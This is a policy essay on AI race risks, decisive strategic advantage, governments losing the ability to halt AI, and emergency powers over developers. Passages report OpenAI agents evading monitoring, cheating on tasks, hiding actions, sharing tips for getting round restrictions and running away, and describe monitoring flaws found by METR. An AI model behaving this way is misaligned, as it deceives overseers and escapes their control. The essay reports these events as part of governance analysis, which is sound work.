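The commitment problem is worse between states because no court can enforce their agreements. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then hold it to its earlier treaties. A rival might welcome that country's success if the country could guarantee that it would share the benefits and leave others alone, but without such a guarantee the rival has a reason to strike first.

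In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to turn this danger into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The hope is that no state will try if it expects this response. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the sabotage as ranging from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

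In the terms of the worked example, sabotage would harm the attacking state less than war. That makes the threat more believable, but a smaller fall in power is also enough to make a state carry it out. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar point about attacks that stop short of nuclear weapons. A state might be more willing to launch one because it thinks its rival would not respond with full force.

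Katzke and Futerman argue mainly against the claim that the United States must race to superintelligence before China gets there. Supporters of a race assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that such an advantage requires a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it in time. But a sudden, decisive leap would also give rivals the strongest reason to attack.

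Katzke and Futerman see three ways a country might race without provoking an attack, and find problems with all of them. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no rivals to race against. It might keep the project secret, but data centres and their energy use are hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could win, in which case the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. If rivals can steal the research, the leader loses much of its advantage, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman assume a decisive advantage for the sake of argument without defending the idea, so readers who doubt it have little reason to accept their conclusion.

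Katzke and Futerman also think that states could agree not to race. In their illustrative payoffs, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same, so inspections would not have to be perfect. But if a state gained 9 instead of 2 by racing alone, it would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back, and if it gained more than 10, it would race whatever the other did. They think winning alone would be bad even for the winner, which might lose control of the system or lose its democracy to the few people who ran it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a model of the race to include shared risks such as misalignment, and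 finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power between nuclear states as much as these arguments suppose. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would neither enable a reliable first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power nor provide a perfect defence. Nobody could test such a strike realistically beforehand, and the defender could respond with decoys or different ways of delivering its weapons. A state that can still destroy its rival's cities keeps the power that matters most, so it has much less reason to start a preventive war. In the same collection, Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so they might strike because they fear losing their deterrent, even if the fear is unfounded.

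The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous in itself because it makes companies and countries cut corners. The commitment problem supports Brundage's worry, but Kreps is right that slow progress in secret is not safe either, because a state that cannot see what its rival is doing may attack in the mistaken belief that the rival's capabilities have jumped.

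Sabotage also requires a state to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge. Satellites can show a data centre, but not which algorithms are running in it. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* is sceptical of the whole scheme. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends it, replying that building superintelligence creates the incentive for conflict whether or not anyone adopts the proposal. That is a fair answer to people who blame the proposal for the danger, but a state would still have to decide, on poor evidence, whether a rival is close to superintelligence.

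Other proposals try to reduce the reasons for attacking. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats. AGI Rideout, a strategy from the research organisation RAND, would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A country that can withstand a rival's breakthrough loses less power when it happens. Forethought's advice to give outsiders credible reassurances is harder to follow, because a rising power lacks credibility. The LessWrong essay suggests much better lie detection, or AI systems that would refuse to help their own government disempower other countries. Neither is ready to support a treaty, and outsiders would need a way to check that the systems would really refuse.

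### What the example leaves out

The worked example has only two players, but the United States has three leading developers. If the government seized one, the others might expect to be next and move first. But officials can buy from a competitor when one company becomes difficult, so a jump at a single developer may reduce the government's power by less than in the example. Powell notes that his condition does not strictly apply to more than two players.

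The two sides in the example also agree on the government's chance of success. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance at fifty-fifty. The Japanese knew more about their own army and about Russian weaknesses, but explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. A developer likewise cannot prove how well it could resist a takeover without showing officials what to prevent. If the government thought its chance was 70% and the developer thought it was 40%, the developer would offer concessions worth 1 to a government that wanted 4. The government would then seize the developer even though its own power was not falling.

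Elections can make a president more or less inclined to attempt a takeover. A president who expects to leave office soon has less reason to attempt one, because a successor will enjoy most of the benefit. With a 50% chance of losing office each period, permanent control would be worth only about 1.8 to the president instead of 10, so a takeover that cost 3 would never be worthwhile.

Powell shows that a leader may also start a fight to stay in power, even if the fight is bad for the country. Suppose a president cares only about having control while in office, and has an 80% chance of staying in office after a takeover but a 40% chance after a deal. In the example, the takeover is worth 4 to the government, so it is worth 3.2 to the president. The best deal the developer would accept is worth 7 to the government but only 2.8 to the president. The president would therefore choose the takeover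 even if AI capabilities were not changing.

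## Can gradual progress still leave governments too late?

A government that loses power over AI developers slowly can keep bargaining, because no single loss is big enough to make it seize a company while it still can. But it may end up unable to stop dangerous AI development, whatever it is willing to do. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how that could happen. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose main concern is that AI could wipe out humanity.

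### Fifteen ways to lose the ability to stop

Barnett starts with a plan for halting AI development and looks for anything that would make it fail. Under the plan, governments ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. They move all large clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, track new chips, and restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade. States let one another check that they are complying. People could keep using existing models as long as none was already catastrophically dangerous. The plan focuses on training because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

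Barnett finds fifteen threats to this plan, in four groups:

- Governments lose track of the hardware. Smugglers or armies hide chips, chip-making spreads beyond today's handful of factories, or somebody defeats the monitoring.
- The limit on training stops working. Developers learn to spread one run over many small clusters, better algorithms or new methods make small runs dangerous, or the restrictions on research fail.
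- Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, publishes its weights, or lets loose a model that can copy itself and keep running without people.
- Politics gets in the way. Societies come to depend on AI, the companies gain influence, rival states refuse inspections, leaders won't enforce the rules, or geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China make an agreement impossible.

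One failure can cause another. Barnett thinks that eight of the other fourteen failures could lead directly to someone training a dangerous model. For example, if a major state refuses inspections, restrictions on research may collapse. Researchers might then find more efficient algorithms, and someone might use them to train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for inspectors to watch. The model's weights might then leak.

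Barnett considers five of the fifteen almost impossible to reverse: progress in algorithms, new methods of building AI, and the training, release or escape of a dangerous model. Nobody can make researchers forget an idea, and a state that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that it had done so. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

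Barnett's strongest numerical evidence is about algorithms. Estimates of how much they reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. After 18 months, a run of the same length would take about 19,000 chips at the low estimate, which inspectors could probably find, and about 215 at the high one, which would fit in a single room.

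The rest of the evidence is about trends. People are smuggling chips, smaller countries are buying more of them, companies keep publishing ways to spread out training, and the leading developers are trying to automate AI research. More reassuringly, relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell when a model is capable enough to start a dangerous chain of successors. The evidence that governments are losing their chance to act is therefore much stronger than any estimate of when they will lose it.

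Barnett assumes that governments need the ability to stop AI development everywhere and to check that everyone has stopped. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and a colleague, Aaron Scher, treat catastrophe as the likely result of the present course. On that view, a US government that could veto every American release would still lack the control it needs if a company abroad could train a dangerous model. Someone who mainly fears that criminals will misuse American models would say that the same government had most of the control it needed. But slowing or steering development with any confidence takes much the same monitoring as halting it, so the list also matters to people who would never want a halt.

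### What a delay costs

Suppose lawmakers take 18 months to turn a proposal into rules in force. METR now estimates that the length of task AI models can manage doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double five times before the rules took effect, growing 32-fold. Over 60 days, the deadline the June executive order gave agencies for setting up their cyber tests, it would grow by a factor of about 1.5. The last column uses METR's earlier doubling time of seven months.

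| Delay | Growth in task length at the current pace | Growth at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 60 days | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 120 days | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times |

Lawmakers who began work when the best models could do 27-hour tasks would finish when models could do tasks of about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work for a skilled person. To have rules in force before models can do a month of skilled work, about 170 hours, they would have to start when models could do tasks of only about 5 hours. By the spring of 2026, the best public model could already do tasks of about 12 hours.

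The length of the tasks a model can complete is only a rough measure of the power it gives its owner. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and that power also depends on money, access to other people's computers and how well others defend themselves. Barnett thinks benchmarks often miss important abilities, so officials can't easily translate a score into a level of risk or use it to set a red line.

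The table also leaves out the government's own gains from AI. Officials who used the same models to draft rules and inspect software would fall behind more slowly. The relevant measure is the strongest developer's lead over everyone who might restrain it, and that lead can stay small while everyone's abilities grow 32-fold.

### Can a short lead become a decisive one?

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that the gap could become dangerous without any jump. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's view that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one AI project would be able to take over the world if it chose to.

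Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thinks the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. By that reasoning, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them all. No country got that far ahead, because industrial secrets are hard to keep across a whole economy. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out.

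If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, the lead a project needs should shrink in proportion, from 30 years to three years at the slower rate or about four months at the faster one. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could plausibly get that far ahead. It could also keep its lead, because one company guards secrets better than an economy does, and investors will fund a laboratory for years without a profit. Spying would not speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

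Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose each project finds 100 useful ideas a year, and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, so its nearest rival is three years behind. At that pace, the 30-year lead needed for dominance would be 3,000 ideas. If research speeds up tenfold, a three-year lead is enough for dominance, but three years of research now produce 3,000 ideas. The leader still has only 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival can match them in less than four months, so the faster pace has brought the leader no closer to dominance.

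Kokotajlo compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars joining a motorway. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but a car that set off three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically. So a project that depends mostly on public discoveries will find it very hard to stay years ahead while research accelerates.

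Kokotajlo still holds that a short lead would be enough in a fast-changing world and that such leads are fairly common. Whether a project can keep its lead depends on how much of the progress it makes itself. He thinks a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. That is easier to imagine if the company's own AI systems do most of its research and it doesn't share them. The best downloadable models are now about four months behind the best closed ones, which is at the bottom of the range of leads Kokotajlo considers sufficient. But he meant that range for a world changing 100 times faster than it did during the Industrial Revolution, so a four-month lead today comes nowhere near giving a company dominance.

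### Progress that outsiders cannot see

A company can make a lot of progress in private by using a model before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why AI companies may increasingly do so. AI that can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, may be worth more to a company if used internally than if sold. Holding a model back also keeps competitors from learning from it. The leading company could then use its lead to get further ahead.

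The public evidence is thin, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge, and their examples are old. OpenAI used GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. A six-month delay would hide more progress now than it did then. At the current pace, it would hide a threefold increase in task length.

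Hidden models can also speed up research, so that outsiders misjudge how fast AI is advancing as well as how capable it already is. Stix and colleagues imagine a company whose algorithms become three times as efficient every year, until an internal AI system raises that to nine times. A year of progress at the old rate then takes six months, because two triplings make a ninefold gain. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but the company is moving only twice as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was also about a doubling, though on a different measure.

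Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but outsiders have to rely on the company for information about an internal one, which may be running with fewer safeguards. For instance, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply even with harmful requests. Governments may already have some legal grounds to ask about such models. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union and found that most could be read as covering internal use. But a company could contest that reading, and a regulator would first have to know that the model existed.

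Kokotajlo now wants much more openness. According to Lawfare, his plan *AI 2040*, written with many co-authors, calls for the United States and China to be extremely transparent about their AI research so that neither has to race without knowing what the other is doing.

### What outsiders saw in 2026

Outsiders' closest look at a company's control of its own agents came from the safety groups METR and Redwood Research. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, each group had one researcher inside OpenAI with access to its internal code and documents, and to some of its technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the computers the researchers used never left the building.

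METR investigated how much of the activity of OpenAI's agents the company monitored and whether an agent could escape the monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. METR found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions, and two settings that could turn off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI's coding agents could also, in principle, have bypassed their security limits and done anything the person running them was allowed to do. METR did not show that any agent had done these things.

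OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The summary came out on 22 October but described the system as of 21 July. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that models could complete grew by about 80% between those dates. Outsiders therefore got this important information late, and only because OpenAI had let the researchers in.

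Other warnings were harder to miss. The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language website, DseWiki, to exchange tips for getting round restrictions, cheating on tasks and hiding their actions. In late September, after a series of incidents with runaway agents, OpenAI paused the training of new models. The pause was about as clear a response as a government could want, but OpenAI chose to make it, and no American law would have required it.

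There was also a public warning about cryptography. In July, Anthropic's models found previously unknown weaknesses in weakened versions of AES, a widely used encryption method, and in some proposed replacements for today's codes, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026). These weaknesses did not put working systems at risk.

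The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are more serious, because they affect codes now in use. The companies had already told officials about them, and officials alluded to them on 2 December when they called for a faster move to newer standards based on different mathematics. The companies had planned to spend several years on that move but now aim to finish it in the first half of 2027.

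The early reports gave officials time to prepare, as people who trust gradual cooperation would hope, but officials seem to have had less success in influencing the research itself. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to be continuing. "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries," they wrote. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the agency's private efforts to a secret regulatory regime, though the companies can apparently decline its requests.

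### Which losses would anyone notice?

People who expect gradual progress often find it reassuring, because weaker AI systems should cause small accidents before stronger ones can cause large ones, which gives governments time to learn. The events of 2026 partly support this. When models reached outside systems during tests, the companies promised better containment in response, and the cryptographic discoveries prompted a faster change of standards. In both cases, people noticed the problem and acted within months.

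But a warning helps only if it comes early enough. If governments need 18 months to respond, an accident six months before an irreversible loss would reveal the danger too late for them to prevent it. Some losses of control also happen without any accident. The table's last column gives Barnett's view of how hard each loss would be to reverse.

| Loss of control | What might reveal it | Reversal |
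|---|---|---|
| Chip-making spreads to many more countries | New factories and orders for special equipment | Difficult |
| Large numbers of chips go missing | Possibly nothing, since smuggled chips may leave no records | Difficult |
| Somebody publishes a dangerous model's weights | The publication itself | Almost impossible |
| A company trains a dangerous model and keeps it | A disclosure, a leak or an incident | Almost impossible |
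| Better algorithms make small clusters sufficient | Published research, but not a company's private discoveries | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Figures for AI use, with no obvious moment of alarm | Difficult |
| AI companies gain political power | Records of lobbying and donations, in part | Reversible |

Secretly training a dangerous model is the worst case, because outsiders might not find out and nobody could reliably undo it. Dependence on AI is easier to see but harder to react to, because each new use seems sensible on its own. Suppose that switching off the leading models would cost the country $1 billion a day, that this cost doubles every year, and that the government would accept a loss of $60 billion to deal with an emergency. It could order a 30-day shutdown this year for $30 billion and just about afford one next year. The year after, a shutdown would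 cost $120 billion, so the government could no longer afford one even if it still had the legal power to order it.

The American government faced a small version of this problem in February, when it banned Anthropic's technology but gave agencies that relied on it up to six months to stop using it. A halt to new training would be less painful than a shutdown, since people could keep using existing models. But investors who paid for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving would fight a halt too.

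Barnett expects the companies to resist restraint as they grow richer. Their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI, stand to gain enormously from it, and already lobby against regulation. The companies could also use their own models to sway public opinion. One AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site meant to discredit its critics.

Barnett rates this influence as reversible, and in principle voters and legislators can reverse it. That is probably too optimistic if it grows alongside government dependence on the companies, because Barnett thinks influence and dependence make each other worse. Officials who need a company's models have less reason to challenge its lobbying, and successful lobbying brings the models into more agencies. Kokotajlo similarly worries less about a company fighting the US government than about one gradually taking it over through lobbying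 and activism, with AI's help. Benchmarks would not measure this, but Barnett notes that job losses or serious misuse of AI could turn the public against the companies first.

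## Can gradual influence be backed by emergency powers prepared in advance?

A government that expects to act late can prepare by gradually building its access and skill while setting out in law who may halt or take over a developer, on what grounds and for how long. This emergency power would go unused as long as ordinary oversight was enough. American financial regulators have worked roughly this way since 2008, with mixed but mostly encouraging results.

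### Takeover powers in finance

In 2008 two shareholder-owned companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, owned or guaranteed almost half of American home loans, and falling house prices were wiping out their capital. Their regulator could already appoint a conservator to run a company in place of its board, but it had no money to support them and no power to liquidate them. On 30 July, President George W. Bush signed a law that created a stronger regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and let the Treasury invest in the companies until the end of 2009. The agency took over both on 6 September, 38 days later.

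During those weeks, the Treasury hired the bank Morgan Stanley to examine the companies' books. Officials told the chief executives on a Friday, the boards consented on Saturday, and the public found out on Sunday, while markets were closed. The agency had new chief executives ready and kept the rest of the staff. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion to cover losses. On Monday both companies kept buying mortgages, because lenders trusted the Treasury's money and most employees still had the same jobs.

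Only weeks before the conservatorships began, the regulator had rated both companies adequately capitalised, so a trigger based on capital alone would have failed. But the law listed a dozen grounds, including unsafe practices, hiding records from examiners and the company's own consent. The law set no end date, and the conservatorships were still running 17 years later. For much of that time, the Treasury took almost all the profits.

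Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest banks have also had to write "living wills", which are plans for their own orderly failure. Each plan names the services that must not stop, such as payments, and the staff, software and contracts they depend on. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight biggest American banks as not credible. Banks have since rewritten contracts so that suppliers can't end them merely because the bank has failed. An AI developer would need the same clause in its cloud contracts, because a cloud provider can undermine the people in charge, as Microsoft did to OpenAI's board in 2023 by offering to hire the company's staff. To keep staff at Silicon Valley Bank after it collapsed in March 2023, the federal deposit insurer offered them one and a half times their pay for 45 days.

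### How a model differs from a bank

Starting a takeover of an AI developer with a weekend of talks with its chief executive would be risky, because someone could copy the model's weights in the meantime and would then have the model. Banks don't have this problem, since copying a bank's files doesn't give anyone its loans. The order would have to freeze every known copy of the weights first, probably through the cloud companies, and officials would explain it afterwards.

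A developer's danger can also grow by itself in a way that a bank's doesn't. A developer that carries on for another month has a stronger model, which may speed up the next month's work. Banks can fail fast, and Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. But a bank can lose no more than it has and owes, and its decline doesn't make it better at resisting its regulator.

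The remedy differs too, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed money, which the Treasury could supply, while a developer whose researchers had walked out would need expert judgment. A government cannot create that judgment by law in an emergency, so it has to build it up beforehand. This is the best reason for combining emergency powers with gradual influence.

### What should set the power off?

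The Cairo Review expects any of four developments to move Washington towards operational control of developers, or beyond it:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in cyber operations, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer considers general release unsafe.
- Officials lose sight of what is happening, because they learn too late of a training run, a capability jump or a deployment, or cannot evaluate it independently.
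- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models for cyber operations, targeting, logistics or warning of attack.
- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough or the discovery of a large loophole in controls on offshore computing.

These forecasts of what will alarm officials would not all make good law. A capability threshold is the obvious legal ground, but it is too broad on its own. The Review already counts Mythos as an early case, and Anthropic responded as lawmakers would want, by withholding the model. If crossing the threshold exposed a company to seizure, the next company would have a reason to keep quiet. A fairer law would also require a finding that safeguards have failed or that the developer refuses to apply them.

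Loss of visibility works better as a ground for emergency powers if the law defines it as something the company did, such as concealing a training run or turning inspectors away. The 2008 law treated hidden records the same way. Military dependence is a poor ground because it describes what the government wants, not what the developer did wrong. Such a ground would have given the Pentagon an argument for taking over Anthropic in February. After a geopolitical shock, the developer may have done nothing wrong, so officials could more easily justify extra guards on the weights than a change of management.

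### What the law allows and what Congress has before it

The most complete American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists four co-sponsors from both parties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to training runs, unlike any means of influence now in use.

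The secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a written finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. At a hearing, the secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

The table compares the bill with the law used in 2008 and with the EU's AI Act, which is already in force.

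| Part of the regime | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac law, 2008 | FRONTIER Act, proposed | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any of a dozen listed grounds | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Need for action, usually after an information request or evaluation |
| Decision-maker | Director of the housing agency | Commerce secretary | European Commission |
| Review | Company could sue within 30 days | Fast hearing, federal courts in Washington, reports to Congress | EU courts |
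| Carrying on the work | Treasury money, existing staff, new chief executives | None, since an order can only stop or limit work | None |
| Protection of weights | Not relevant | Security rules in the developer's own published framework | Cybersecurity duty for the most capable models |
| End date | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable | None fixed |

Under the EU law the Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough, access to the model itself. It can then require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to start enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. The rules cover models on the European market, so the Commission could have a model withdrawn from that market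 but could not stop a training run in California.

No American bill with an emergency power has become law. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote in December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

The rival AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day, would instead let the homeland security secretary order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. It would also require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Congress could not pass both bills unchanged, because the FRONTIER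 Act would make the commerce secretary's order the only way any federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause would stop two departments from issuing contradictory orders, but officials could still try to justify another directive like June's on some other ground.

American bills mention nationalization only as something to study. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and propose options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights, and nobody could deploy a covered model without complying. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.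 A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn used similar words about nationalization. By June 2026 the Hawley bill had not advanced since its introduction, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

The companies disagree about how much power to concede. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order arrived, it had published options for such a process in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). Under these options, an agency might fine a developer, forbid further deployments or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy, with provisional measures for imminent risks. It might also have to rely on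 listed violations, such as an outside evaluator's finding of significant risk, rather than its own view of the danger.

Under that last rule the commerce secretary probably could not have issued the June order, since the evaluators who tested Fable 5 had found only narrow ways around its safeguards. The framework also lets the agency block only deployment, so the agency could not halt a training run or the internal use of a model. OpenAI concedes less. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's own proposal cannot block a deployment.

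### Staff, computers and warning

An order to stop a model is simpler than an order to take it over, because stopping it doesn't require knowing how to run it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) has the most detailed plan for a takeover. It assumes that the US government already runs all AGI development and takes no position on whether that would be wise, but its seven safety features are a fair list of what a government would need on the first day of a takeover.

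| Safety feature | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports from technical teams, an emergency channel and protection for dissenters |
| Pause protocols | Risk thresholds agreed beforehand, and a way for junior staff or the president to stop a run |
| Board oversight | Civilian technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or refuse new training |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team that checks the safeguards and another that only estimates the danger |
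| Geopolitics division | Plans for crises such as stolen weights, a threat of war or a coup inside the project |
| Verification project | Tools for checking that other countries keep an agreement to restrain AI |
| Automated research plan | Limits on the authority of AI researchers and on how far they may speed up the work |

Several features would be useful long before any takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a report whenever effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. At the time, OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold rise and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold rise. If effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, as recent trends in chips and algorithms imply, a doubling rule would produce a report roughly every three months, and a sixfold rule would produce one about every eight months.

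CRITIC, the system through which American intelligence agencies send urgent warnings to the president, is a precedent for the emergency channel. In its first year it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Under the pause protocol, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model so that the model could not persuade them against a halt. The person who called the halt would have to justify it in writing within about an hour, and more senior people would have to approve each extension. Only the board could settle a dispute about restarting, and restarting would take a supermajority.

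Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a watertight safety case for systems much stronger than today's, so a project that followed the plan's rules would probably have to pause. A government that took over a developer to win a race would be tempted to drop those rules.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) had already proposed parts of this agenda in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. They considered three emergencies: an AI escapes control after speeding up AI research, a foreign actor steals model weights, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. They recommended resident inspectors in AI companies, a hotline with trained staff, agreed red lines, regular drills and a clear division of work between agencies.

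Events have since moved towards those scenarios faster than the government has prepared for them. The first scenario began with an AI that made research two or three times as fast, and METR has now estimated a speed-up of about two at Anthropic. A milder version of the third happened in June 2026, in cyber operations instead of biology. The government learned of the problem when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the White House, not through inspectors or a hotline, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Outside evaluators have worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic since then, but at the companies' invitation.

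The US government has put its own needs first in planning to keep AI services running. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help keep the Pentagon's copies running during a dispute, but it does nothing for hospitals or banks that rent the same model.

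### Slow, fast and hidden progress

If capabilities rise slowly, an emergency power prepared in advance has few drawbacks and is rarely used. A provisional and a final order under the FRONTIER Act would together cover 135 days. At the earlier pace of progress, when the length of task AI could complete doubled every seven months, that length would grow about 1.6 times over those 135 days. A halted developer could fix its safeguards and resume work without falling far behind. Officials would be more likely to forget how to use the power than to use it badly. The State Department still rehearses the delivery of CRITIC messages to prevent this kind of forgetting.

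Fast but visible progress is closer to what is happening now. Task length would more than double over the same 135 days. The best downloadable models are only about four months behind, so a capability that the secretary had restricted to one company could be free to download by the time the order expired. A single order would then give others time to strengthen their defences, but it could not contain the capability permanently.

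The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also put its provisions into effect in the wrong order. Officials would have 180 days to write rules for licensing the independent verifiers who are supposed to warn the secretary, and large developers would have a year to publish their first safety frameworks. For the first months, the secretary would therefore have a strong power but few sources of information, unless existing evaluators filled in.

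A hidden jump is the hardest case. The bill would require a verifier only at developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it. But a rich start-up with nothing yet to sell would not need a verifier or have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. It would have to report only actual incidents, such as stolen weights or loss of control.

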